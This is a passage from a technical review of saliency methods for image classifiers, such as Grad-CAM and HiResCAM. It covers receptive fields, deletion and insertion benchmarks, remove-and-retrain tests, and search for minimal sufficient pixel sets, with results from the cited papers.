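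Paid online workers also compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, with five people answering each question about a pair. In 16 of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM patch to be larger. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14%, but for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM 22% of the time and HiResCAM 68%. In one photo of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the score. A user who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have thought the classifier relied on the plant alone.

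This error is hard to notice because a larger patch often covers more of the object and so looks more convincing. In examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor could wrongly conclude from the Grad-CAM map that the model had used the wrong organ.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the first assumption on a modified VGG16. They removed its final pooling layer, which left a 14 by 14 grid of cells before the fully connected layers. They then set every weight applied to the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them at zero throughout training, so they knew that only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

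Cells in those five rows also depend on pixels some distance below them. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still classified photographs well, with the correct label among its top five answers for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

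The researchers made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the unusable strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another. To measure how much of each heatmap lay in the strip, they divided the norm of the strip's values (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map.

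| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Eigen-CAM uses principal component analysis to combine the feature maps, and Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest class score. The correct share is zero for every method. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49% on this measure, and Eigen-CAM did no better. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is less than half of that but still a clear error.

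This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. A channel that responds to fur is active on both animals. The upper animal raises the class score, so the channel gets a positive weight, which also applies to the lower animal. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure changes in the output instead of gradients, but they have the same flaw because they also score whole channels.

The test images are close to a worst case, because they place a second animal of the same class where the network cannot use it. The shares would probably be lower for photographs with only grass or floor at the bottom. The shares also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

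Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related theorem about a small network with random weights, which has one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the ignored half. Before the ReLU, positive and negative values are equally likely in that half, and the average is positive only because the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Grad-CAM can therefore wrongly highlight any location there that is not completely black, but will not necessarily do so in a particular map. The experiment is better evidence about trained networks.

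HiResCAM's score is zero because the zeroed weights make the gradient zero in the bottom nine rows of cells. HiResCAM's proof does not explain this score, since it does not apply to this network, which has three fully connected layers. LayerCAM, which the researchers did not test, would also give zero in those rows because it too multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell.

However, HiResCAM also left blank some areas that the network could use. Its maps were zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the output. The 37% just above that strip could change the class score but could never appear on the map, so the second assumption fails.

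### How much of the image one cell depends on

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a network in which each layer feeds only the next:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the filter's width in layer l, and s_l is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. A filter in a late layer adds more pixels than one in an early layer because neighbouring cells in late layers are farther apart on the image.

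In VGG16, each cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The width starts at 1 pixel. The convolutions in the five successive blocks add 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96 pixels, and the four pooling layers between the blocks add 1, 2, 4 and 8. A heatmap shows the cell as a square 16 pixels wide, about 1/150 of the area that can affect it.

This explains the blank area in the HiResCAM maps. The fifth row of cells is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, and its receptive field extends 98 pixels further down, to pixel row 170, just above the unusable strip. HiResCAM draws the five usable rows of cells where they lie, in roughly the top 80 pixel rows, even when the evidence came from much lower down.

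Deeper networks have even wider receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. Since ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, every cell in its last layer can in principle depend on the whole image. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that in the worst case a map may assign no importance to the pixel responsible for the prediction, because the high-scoring cell is somewhere else in the map but has that pixel in its receptive field.

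### Most of the influence comes from the middle

The full receptive field overstates the problem, because its pixels do not have equal influence. A pixel near the centre can affect the cell through many more paths in the overlapping filters than a pixel at the edge can. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's activation with respect to that pixel. They proved that, in simplified networks, this influence roughly follows a bell curve around the centre.

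For n layers with filters k pixels wide, equal weights and steps of one pixel, the standard deviation of this curve is

√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With 24 layers and 3-pixel filters, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only 4 pixels. About 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 16 pixels. The full width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number, so the effective fraction of the field shrinks as a network gets deeper.

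This supports treating a cell as an approximate location in the image. But the proof assumes much simpler networks than the ones people use Grad-CAM to explain, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field grows during training in some deep networks. Layers that shrink the grid also widen this field.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each cell's value over the image in a bell curve as wide as the effective receptive field, then adds up the contributions at each pixel. This replaces the usual enlargement of the map, which blends each cell with its nearest neighbours however far the cell's influence extends. The resulting map shows the uncertainty about location more accurately, provided that the same bell shape suits every cell.

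Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found that a Grad-CAM heatmap does not mark the places the model used. They took one cell at a time from a 7 by 7 grid of activations, changed the image's pixels in up to 500 small steps to push that cell's activation towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small area, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended largely on the centre of the face. In a shallower network, top-row cells depended on pixels closer to their own position.

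Zhang and Günther conclude that methods based on class activation mapping are unreliable. Their examples disprove a strict match between cells and patches, but they are too few to show how often a map marks the wrong place. Their procedure also finds the pixels that most effectively switch a cell off, which may not be the ones that switched it on.

### Background cells that carry the object's evidence

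Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested five networks on the whole ImageNet validation set. Each network averages its final cells and then applies one linear layer. Applying that layer to each cell before the averaging gives every cell its own prediction. Karjauv counted the images in which at least one cell entirely outside the object's bounding box predicted the correct class, then hid the object and counted again.

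| Network | Whole photograph | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT (transformer) | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The first three networks are convolutional. In Swin, the share fell by 53 percentage points, so in at least 53% of the images the background cells were enough to identify the class only while the object was visible. The information in those cells came from the object, but a heatmap would highlight the grass or sky around it. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for proof that the network relies on the background.

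ResNet-50's share fell by only 6 points, even though each of its cells can depend on the whole image. This agrees with the finding that distant pixels usually have little influence. Some effects may be larger than the average, because in certain classes the convolutional networks predicted the correct class from the background more often after the object was hidden.

About a third of the images still had a correct background cell when the object was covered, which suggests that the surroundings alone can indicate the class. High heatmap values outside the object can therefore mean either that the network uses the background or that the cell has picked up information from the object. Hiding the object and running the network again helps to tell these apart, though the fill used to hide it may also affect the result.

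All five networks end in averaging and one linear layer, so their class activation maps divide the logit exactly among the cells, but the misplaced evidence still appears. HiResCAM's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers which cells raised the score but not which pixels determined the values in those cells.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Self-attention mixes information from the whole image into each of a transformer's patch tokens. Arranging these tokens into a grid restores the layout of the patches but does not undo the mixing.

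A transformer also has no single set of numbers that corresponds to the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list the choices that someone has to make before the method is fully defined:

- The layer. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one in their examples.
- The numbers to use within that layer. There are six main options: the tokens before attention, the table of attention strengths between tokens, the output of the attention step, the tokens before the feedforward step that follows, the output of that step, and the layer's final output.
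- The score to differentiate, such as a logit or a probability.
- The source of the channel weights. They can be the average gradient over all patch tokens or the gradient at the classification token alone.
- The treatment of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step. Adding them up before the ReLU gives a different map from adding them up after it.
- The conversion to an image, which includes removing the classification token, arranging the remaining tokens and enlarging the grid.

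A map made from patch tokens shows which patches' features contribute to the score, while one made from the classification token's attention strengths shows how strongly that token attends to each patch.

Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps of the same prediction for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Its 12 layers, the six sets of numbers and the two sources of weights alone give 144 combinations. In maps for a correctly classified photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog. This example shows that the choice of combination matters, though one photograph is not enough to show which is best.

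Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. ViT-B/16 calculates its class scores from the classification token alone, and the patch tokens can't affect that token after the final attention step, so their gradients are zero for every image. A popular software library avoids this by reading the tokens just before the final attention step. Swin doesn't have this problem because it averages its patch tokens instead of using a classification token, but its cells still contain evidence from elsewhere in the image.

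Wall and colleagues then examined how researchers report these choices. From about 550 candidates, they found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, including models that combine images with text. They read all 175 and classified what each one cited for its method:

| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| only work designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
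| a justification, or a transformer version that the paper said it used | 26 |
| a transformer version, without saying that the paper used it | 18 |
| only a software library | 17 |
| no source | 13 |

Only 26 papers, or 15%, gave a clear basis for the adaptation, and those 26 used 13 different methods. The audit counts citations and justifications but does not report how often papers left out each individual choice, and a paper that cited only the original Grad-CAM work could still have named its layer. The search also covered only publicly available papers from a limited set of conferences and journals. Even so, Wall and colleagues found that most of the papers did not describe their procedure fully enough to reproduce the heatmap.

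Of the papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 used them as part of a larger method, for example to choose which patches to mask or to produce a first outline of an object. In those 23 papers, an unstated choice can change the system's output as well as the heatmap readers see.

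## Comparing methods by deleting and restoring regions

The correct heatmap for a real classifier isn't known, so researchers often compare methods with deletion and insertion tests, which hide or restore regions in the order that a heatmap ranks them.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the usual form of both tests alongside RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

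1. Rank the pixels or regions by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a fill and record the class probability.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left of the picture.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the picture removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. If there are many small steps, the deletion area is roughly the average class score along the way:

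deletion area ≈ (1/N) Σ_k f(image without its k highest-ranked regions)

where N is the number of regions and f is the class score.

Suppose a photograph has four regions: a dog's head, its body, its lead and a lawn. When visible, the head adds 0.5 to the score for "dog", the body adds 0.3, the lead adds 0.2 and the lawn adds nothing. The table compares two heatmaps, one that ranks the regions correctly and one that wrongly puts the lawn first.

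| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, lead, lawn | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Deletion: lawn, head, body, lead | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Insertion: head, body, lead, lawn | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion: lawn, head, body, lead | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 |

Joining the five points with straight lines divides the first area into four strips, each a quarter wide, with average heights of 0.75, 0.35, 0.1 and 0. The heights add up to 1.2, so the area is a quarter of that, or 0.30. A random order would average 0.50 on both tests.

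Both areas depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learn to Rank*. A map with the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 gets the same areas as one with 100, 3, 2 and 1, although only the first gives the true effect of each region.

The tests therefore cannot settle some disagreements between methods. For the both-needed function, z1·z2, occlusion gives (1, 1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½, 0). The maps differ on how much the head matters, but they rank the regions identically and so get identical areas. For the either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, occlusion's blank map doesn't rank the regions, so its deletion area depends on how the software breaks ties. The area is 0.50 if the lawn is deleted last and 0.83 if it is deleted first.

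Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy, because restoring an oval patch to a plain background could make the classifier predict a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail when only a small region is blurred. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is questionable for a test of explanations because a fill can also fool a classifier by looking like something else.

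Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The order was the same for VGG16. RISE may have had an advantage because it builds its maps from pictures with large parts dimmed to zero, which resemble the pictures in the deletion test.

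### Sharpening a blurred picture

Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed a version of the insertion test called performance information curves. It works like this:

1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Sharpen the regions that the heatmap ranks highest, which gives a picture like a portrait with an out-of-focus background.
3. Compress the picture without loss in the WebP format, and divide its file size by that of the original photograph.
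4. Run the classifier on the picture.
5. Repeat with more of the picture sharpened, and combine the results for many photographs.

An accuracy information curve plots accuracy against relative file size. A softmax information curve replaces accuracy with the softmax probability of the original label, divided by its value for the intact photograph. A larger area under either curve is better.

File size is a proxy for the amount of information in the picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that measuring the sharpened area instead would penalise methods that mark connected regions. A few pixels along the edges of a cat can give a viewer more information than the same number from its fur, and a grainy map can scatter its pixels over much of the picture. They add that people find cluttered maps harder to read.

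The argument about information is reasonable, but readability has nothing to do with what the classifier used. Scattered sharp pixels also compress badly, so this axis favours compact regions like those XRAI produces. These are the areas under the curves:

| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
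| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM are nearly tied in the table from Kapishnikov and colleagues. XRAI leads in three of the four columns, but by only 0.001, 0.017 and 0.003. Grad-CAM leads by 0.011 in the other, for ResNet-50 on the softmax measure. This contradicts their claim under the graphs that XRAI outperforms all other methods, with Grad-CAM close behind.

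Both methods score far better than integrated gradients, even though XRAI starts from the same pixel scores as the version with black and white baselines. Grouping the pixels clearly helps on this test, but some of the gain may come from the choice of axis. The edge detector ignores the classifier completely, yet it beats integrated gradients with a black baseline on ResNet-50's accuracy curve, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the table.

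### How the order of removal changes the winner

Some researchers remove the least important regions first and look for a score that stays high. This is the insertion test in reverse order, so if both tests use the same fill, they produce the same pictures and the same area under the score curve.

Removing the most important regions first can favour a different map from removing the least important first, even with a perfect fill. Suppose the class score is

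½(z1 + z2 − z1·z2) + ½·z3·z4

so that either region 1 or region 2 is enough for half of the score, while regions 3 and 4 are both needed for the other half. Map A ranks the regions 1, 3, 4, 2 and map B ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4.

| | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Map B | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Map B gets the best possible score on deletion and map A gets the best possible score on insertion, but each does badly on the other test. Deletion favours starting with region 3, because removing it immediately halves the score. Insertion favours starting with region 1, which restores half of the score on its own.

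Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how often such reversals happen. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and ranked a handful of attribution methods in 40 ways, which combined:

- five fills: the average colour of the dataset, patches from random training images, colours from the same photograph, a simple inpainter and a diffusion model, which generates realistic content
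- four numbers of regions, from 25 to 5,000
- two ResNet-50 networks with different training.

The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. One example compared three methods. When removed regions were filled in from random training images, integrated gradients ranked best if the most important regions were removed first and worst if the least important were. Filling them in with the diffusion model reversed these two results. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up that favours it.

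### A score for the fill, and a proposed remedy

Blücher and colleagues then looked for a way to tell which set-ups are reliable. They hid random regions of an image and recorded the probability that the classifier still gave to its original class. The average of this probability, taken as the hidden share goes from none of the image to all of it, is their Reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. A low score suggests that the altered images are so unfamiliar to the classifier that it can't use what remains visible.

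The choice of fill affected the score most, and the shape of the regions affected it least. Filling regions with a diffusion model gave the highest scores. Patches from other training images gave low scores, even though every patch came from a real photograph, because they gave the classifier contradictory evidence. The classifier's training also affected the score. One of the two ResNet-50s was trained on heavily altered pictures, and it stayed confident when plain patches covered much of the photograph.

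However, a high R-OMS score doesn't prove that the fill is good, because an inpainter that paints the dog back in will also keep the probability of "dog" high.

R-OMS (R below) also explains much of the disagreement between rankings. It equals the area that a random order would get, so it limits how much a good map can improve on that order. When the most important regions are removed first, a perfect map can lower the area by at most R, to 0. When the least important are removed first, it can raise the area by at most 1 − R, to 1. A realistic fill with a high R can therefore separate methods widely on the first test but only slightly on the second. In the measurements, the gaps between methods grew with R on the first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with R on the second (−0.92).

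The proposed remedy, symmetric relevance gain, subtracts one area from the other:

SRG = area with the least important first − area with the most important first

R cancels out. A random order scores 0 on average, and the highest possible score is 1 whatever the fill. The 40 set-ups now produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining differences involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

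This is a clear improvement, but it makes the rankings more consistent partly by no longer distinguishing between some maps. Maps A and B both have an SRG of 0, the same as a random order. Scoring them equally is defensible if the aim is to assign credit, since all four regions have a Shapley value of ¼. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know which region to hide first, or which one would support the class alone.

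With 25 regions, a standard ResNet-50 and the simple inpainter as the fill, the scores were:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same inpainter | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average-colour fill | 0.40 |
| layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| hiding one region at a time, same inpainter | 0.33 |
| integrated gradients, averaged within regions | 0.23 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Shapley values did best even when they and the test used different fills to replace deleted regions, but matching the fills raised their score by 0.07. Using the same fill for a method and its test therefore favors the method.

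### Retraining the classifier without the important pixels

A more drastic way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) do this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If the ranking was good, the new network should do badly, because the useful pixels are gone.

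An experiment that removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random shows why retraining matters. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it in that form.

Another test used artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 inputs were informative, so the correct answer was known. The worst possible ranking put the 12 useless inputs first. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the informative inputs began to be removed.

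On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ordering of pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy copies of a gradient-based map did much better. The experiment tested only pixel scores, not Grad-CAM or LIME, and required five training runs for each method at each level of removal.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. Because of this difference, ROAR can penalise a correct map. Suppose a map correctly marks the snow that the classifier used to tell wolves from huskies. Once the snow is removed, a new network could learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy might hardly drop, and ROAR would give the map a poor score. Redundant evidence has a similar effect, since accuracy may stay high until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure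 accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden fall.

### What the shape of the hole gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in retraining. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good heatmap marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

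They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed area and x′ the picture after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can learn from the filled picture. The first term on the right is the information in the picture beyond the shape of the hole, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape alone. The third term can cancel the second, but when the shape is visible in the picture, as with a solid fill in a colour that occurs nowhere else, the third term is zero and the total includes all the information leaked by the shape.

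Rong and colleagues address this by filling the deleted region so that it is hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, calculates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. They found that retraining made no significant difference to the results with this fill, so their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also made the ranking of three versions of integrated gradients consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

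ROAR and ROAD both still seem to favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered heatmaps without using the model or the data. Such changes cannot add information about how the classifier works, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three image collections, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD.

An earlier experiment suggests the same thing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that Grad-CAM slightly outscored the paper's own, more detailed method on ROAR, and that smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

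*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* also reports that when pixels were removed from small photographs according to their integrated gradients scores, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them had been removed.

Grad-CAM and other region-level methods have an advantage over pixel scores on these tests, whichever describes the classifier better, probably because deleting pixels by their individual scores leaves scattered holes. A network can often guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing patch, so removing a patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

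### Grad-CAM on breast scans and on newer networks

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied these pitfalls using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans. The fourth method blocked the patch inside the transformer's attention layers, so it needed no fill.

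| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Blocked patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention strengths and gradients from all layers. With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Grad-CAM beat random by 0.176 when patches were blocked instead. A researcher who tested only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

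Poolpol and colleagues stress that the top two methods swap ranks depending on the fill, but the differences are small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap whichever fill is used. The stronger result is that a bad fill can hide a large difference between a useful map and a random one. Poolpol and colleagues prefer blocked patches. Blücher and colleagues offer some support for this choice, finding that omitting patches from a vision transformer affected its predictions much as a diffusion model's fill did.

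The researchers also warn against comparing class-specific maps with maps that don't depend on a class. Attention strengths are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM starts from one class's score. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from targeting a specific class.

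The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking may differ for a better one.

Schinagl and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They tested one convolutional network, ConvNeXt Small, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, whose patches are 16 and 32 pixels wide. The areas below are for the predicted class, averaged over three fills: black, the average ImageNet colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. They exclude the paper's own method, which is trained to optimise these two areas directly.

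| Network | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Small | Score-CAM | 0.378 | 0.543 |
| ConvNeXt Small | Ablation-CAM | 0.334 | 0.589 |
| ConvNeXt Small | Grad-CAM++ | 0.316 | 0.601 |
| ConvNeXt Small | Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |
| ConvNeXt Small | HiResCAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| ViT-B/16 | integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 |
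| ViT-B/16 | Transformer Input Sampling | 0.142 | 0.638 |
| ViT-B/32 | Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.529 |
| ViT-B/32 | integrated gradients | 0.190 | 0.554 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer Input Sampling | 0.170 | 0.609 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM tie on ConvNeXt, as expected for a network that averages its last feature maps. Score-CAM comes last, although it beat Grad-CAM in its inventors' test. The different test doesn't fully explain this. Schinagl and colleagues also multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which is closer to the inventors' test, and Score-CAM still did worse, with the class score falling by 56% compared with 42% for Grad-CAM.

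The order of the methods in each part of the table was the same with all three fills, although the areas themselves changed considerably. Grad-CAM's deletion area on ViT-B/16, for example, was 0.254 with black and 0.323 with blur. Most gaps between methods were wide enough that such changes didn't affect the order, at least with these simple fills.

Grad-CAM did worse than every other method in the comparison on both ImageNet transformers, but it was among the best on the breast scans. The comparisons used different networks, images and competing methods, and perhaps different versions of Grad-CAM.

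## Searching for the best order of regions

Deletion and insertion tests evaluate an order of regions that another method has produced. Some methods instead search directly for the order that would score best on these tests, or for the smallest set of regions that preserves the class score. They aren't designed to divide credit fairly among the regions.

### Smallest sufficient sets

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give its original label when all other pixels have a background colour. "Minimal" means that no pixel in the set can be left out. The definition works equally well for regions.

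For the both-needed function, z1·z2, the only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2}. The either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, has two, {1} and {2}, because one dog is enough. Sufficient sets therefore distinguish the test functions, but LIME and Shapley values do not. If software returns only {1}, however, the user can't tell that the second dog alone would also have been enough.

A minimal set is not always the smallest one. If region 1 is enough alone and regions 2 and 3 are enough only together, {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal.

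Fifty regions can form 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 10¹⁵. Testing them all at 1,000 images a second would take about 36,000 years. Chockler and colleagues argue that an efficient general method is unlikely, because the problem is equivalent to one already known to be DP-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

This result is about the worst case. If showing more of a picture could never turn the right label into a wrong one, 50 runs would be enough to find a minimal set. Each run would hide one more region, which would stay hidden if the label was still right. Real classifiers don't meet that condition, and finding the smallest set could be hard even if they did.

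Chockler and colleagues instead start from each region's responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must first be hidden, leaving the label unchanged, so that hiding this region changes it. In the both-needed picture, k is 0 for the head and the body, so the responsibilities are (1, 1, 0). In the either-enough picture, hiding one dog changes the label only after the other is hidden, so k is 1 for each dog and the responsibilities are (½, ½, 0).

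Exact responsibility is just as hard to compute, so their software splits the image into four parts and tests combinations of them. It then subdivides only the parts with some responsibility, and averages the results over several random divisions. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The resulting set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. The software can also miss evidence if a decisive pixel lies in a large part that seems unimportant, although the researchers did not see this in their experiments.

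### Greedy selection

A greedy search orders the regions one at a time. At each step, it tries each remaining region together with those already chosen and adds the one that gives the highest score.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, use a score with four parts, which have equal weight by default:

- Consistency measures how well the chosen regions alone support the class. It is the cosine similarity between the network's features for those regions and a target, which is either the features of the whole photograph or the final layer's weights for the class.
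- Collaboration measures how little support is left without them. It is 1 minus the same similarity for the rest of the image.
- Confidence is 1 − K/Σ(e_k + 1), where K is the number of classes and e_k is the evidence for class k.
- Effectiveness adds up the distance, in the network's features, from each chosen region to the most similar other chosen region. It discourages the search from picking near-duplicates.

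The last two parts are harder to justify as explanation. The confidence value comes from a separate network trained to estimate its own uncertainty, and the effectiveness term penalizes the second of two similar dogs even if the classifier uses both.

How much each part matters depends on the images. On 600 bird photographs, consistency and collaboration alone gave an insertion area of 0.718, compared with 0.726 for all four parts. On photographs of faces, those two gave 0.362, compared with 0.575 for all four, and effectiveness alone gave 0.562.

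The search also uses an existing heatmap. The researchers cut each bird photograph into 100 patches, ranked them with a method called HSIC-Attribution, and grouped them four at a time into 25 regions. Searching over these regions raised the insertion area from 0.684, the score for HSIC-Attribution alone, to 0.726. Without the heatmap, searches on plain grids of 49, 100 and 196 patches scored 0.690, 0.616 and 0.581, all worse than Grad-CAM alone at 0.722.

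### What greedy search guarantees

The case for greedy search usually rests on submodularity, a property of diminishing returns. A score F is submodular if a region i adds at least as much to a small set A as to any larger set B that contains A:

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B)

The either-enough function has this property, because the first dog adds 1 and the second adds 0. The both-needed function doesn't, because the first part adds 0 and the second adds 1.

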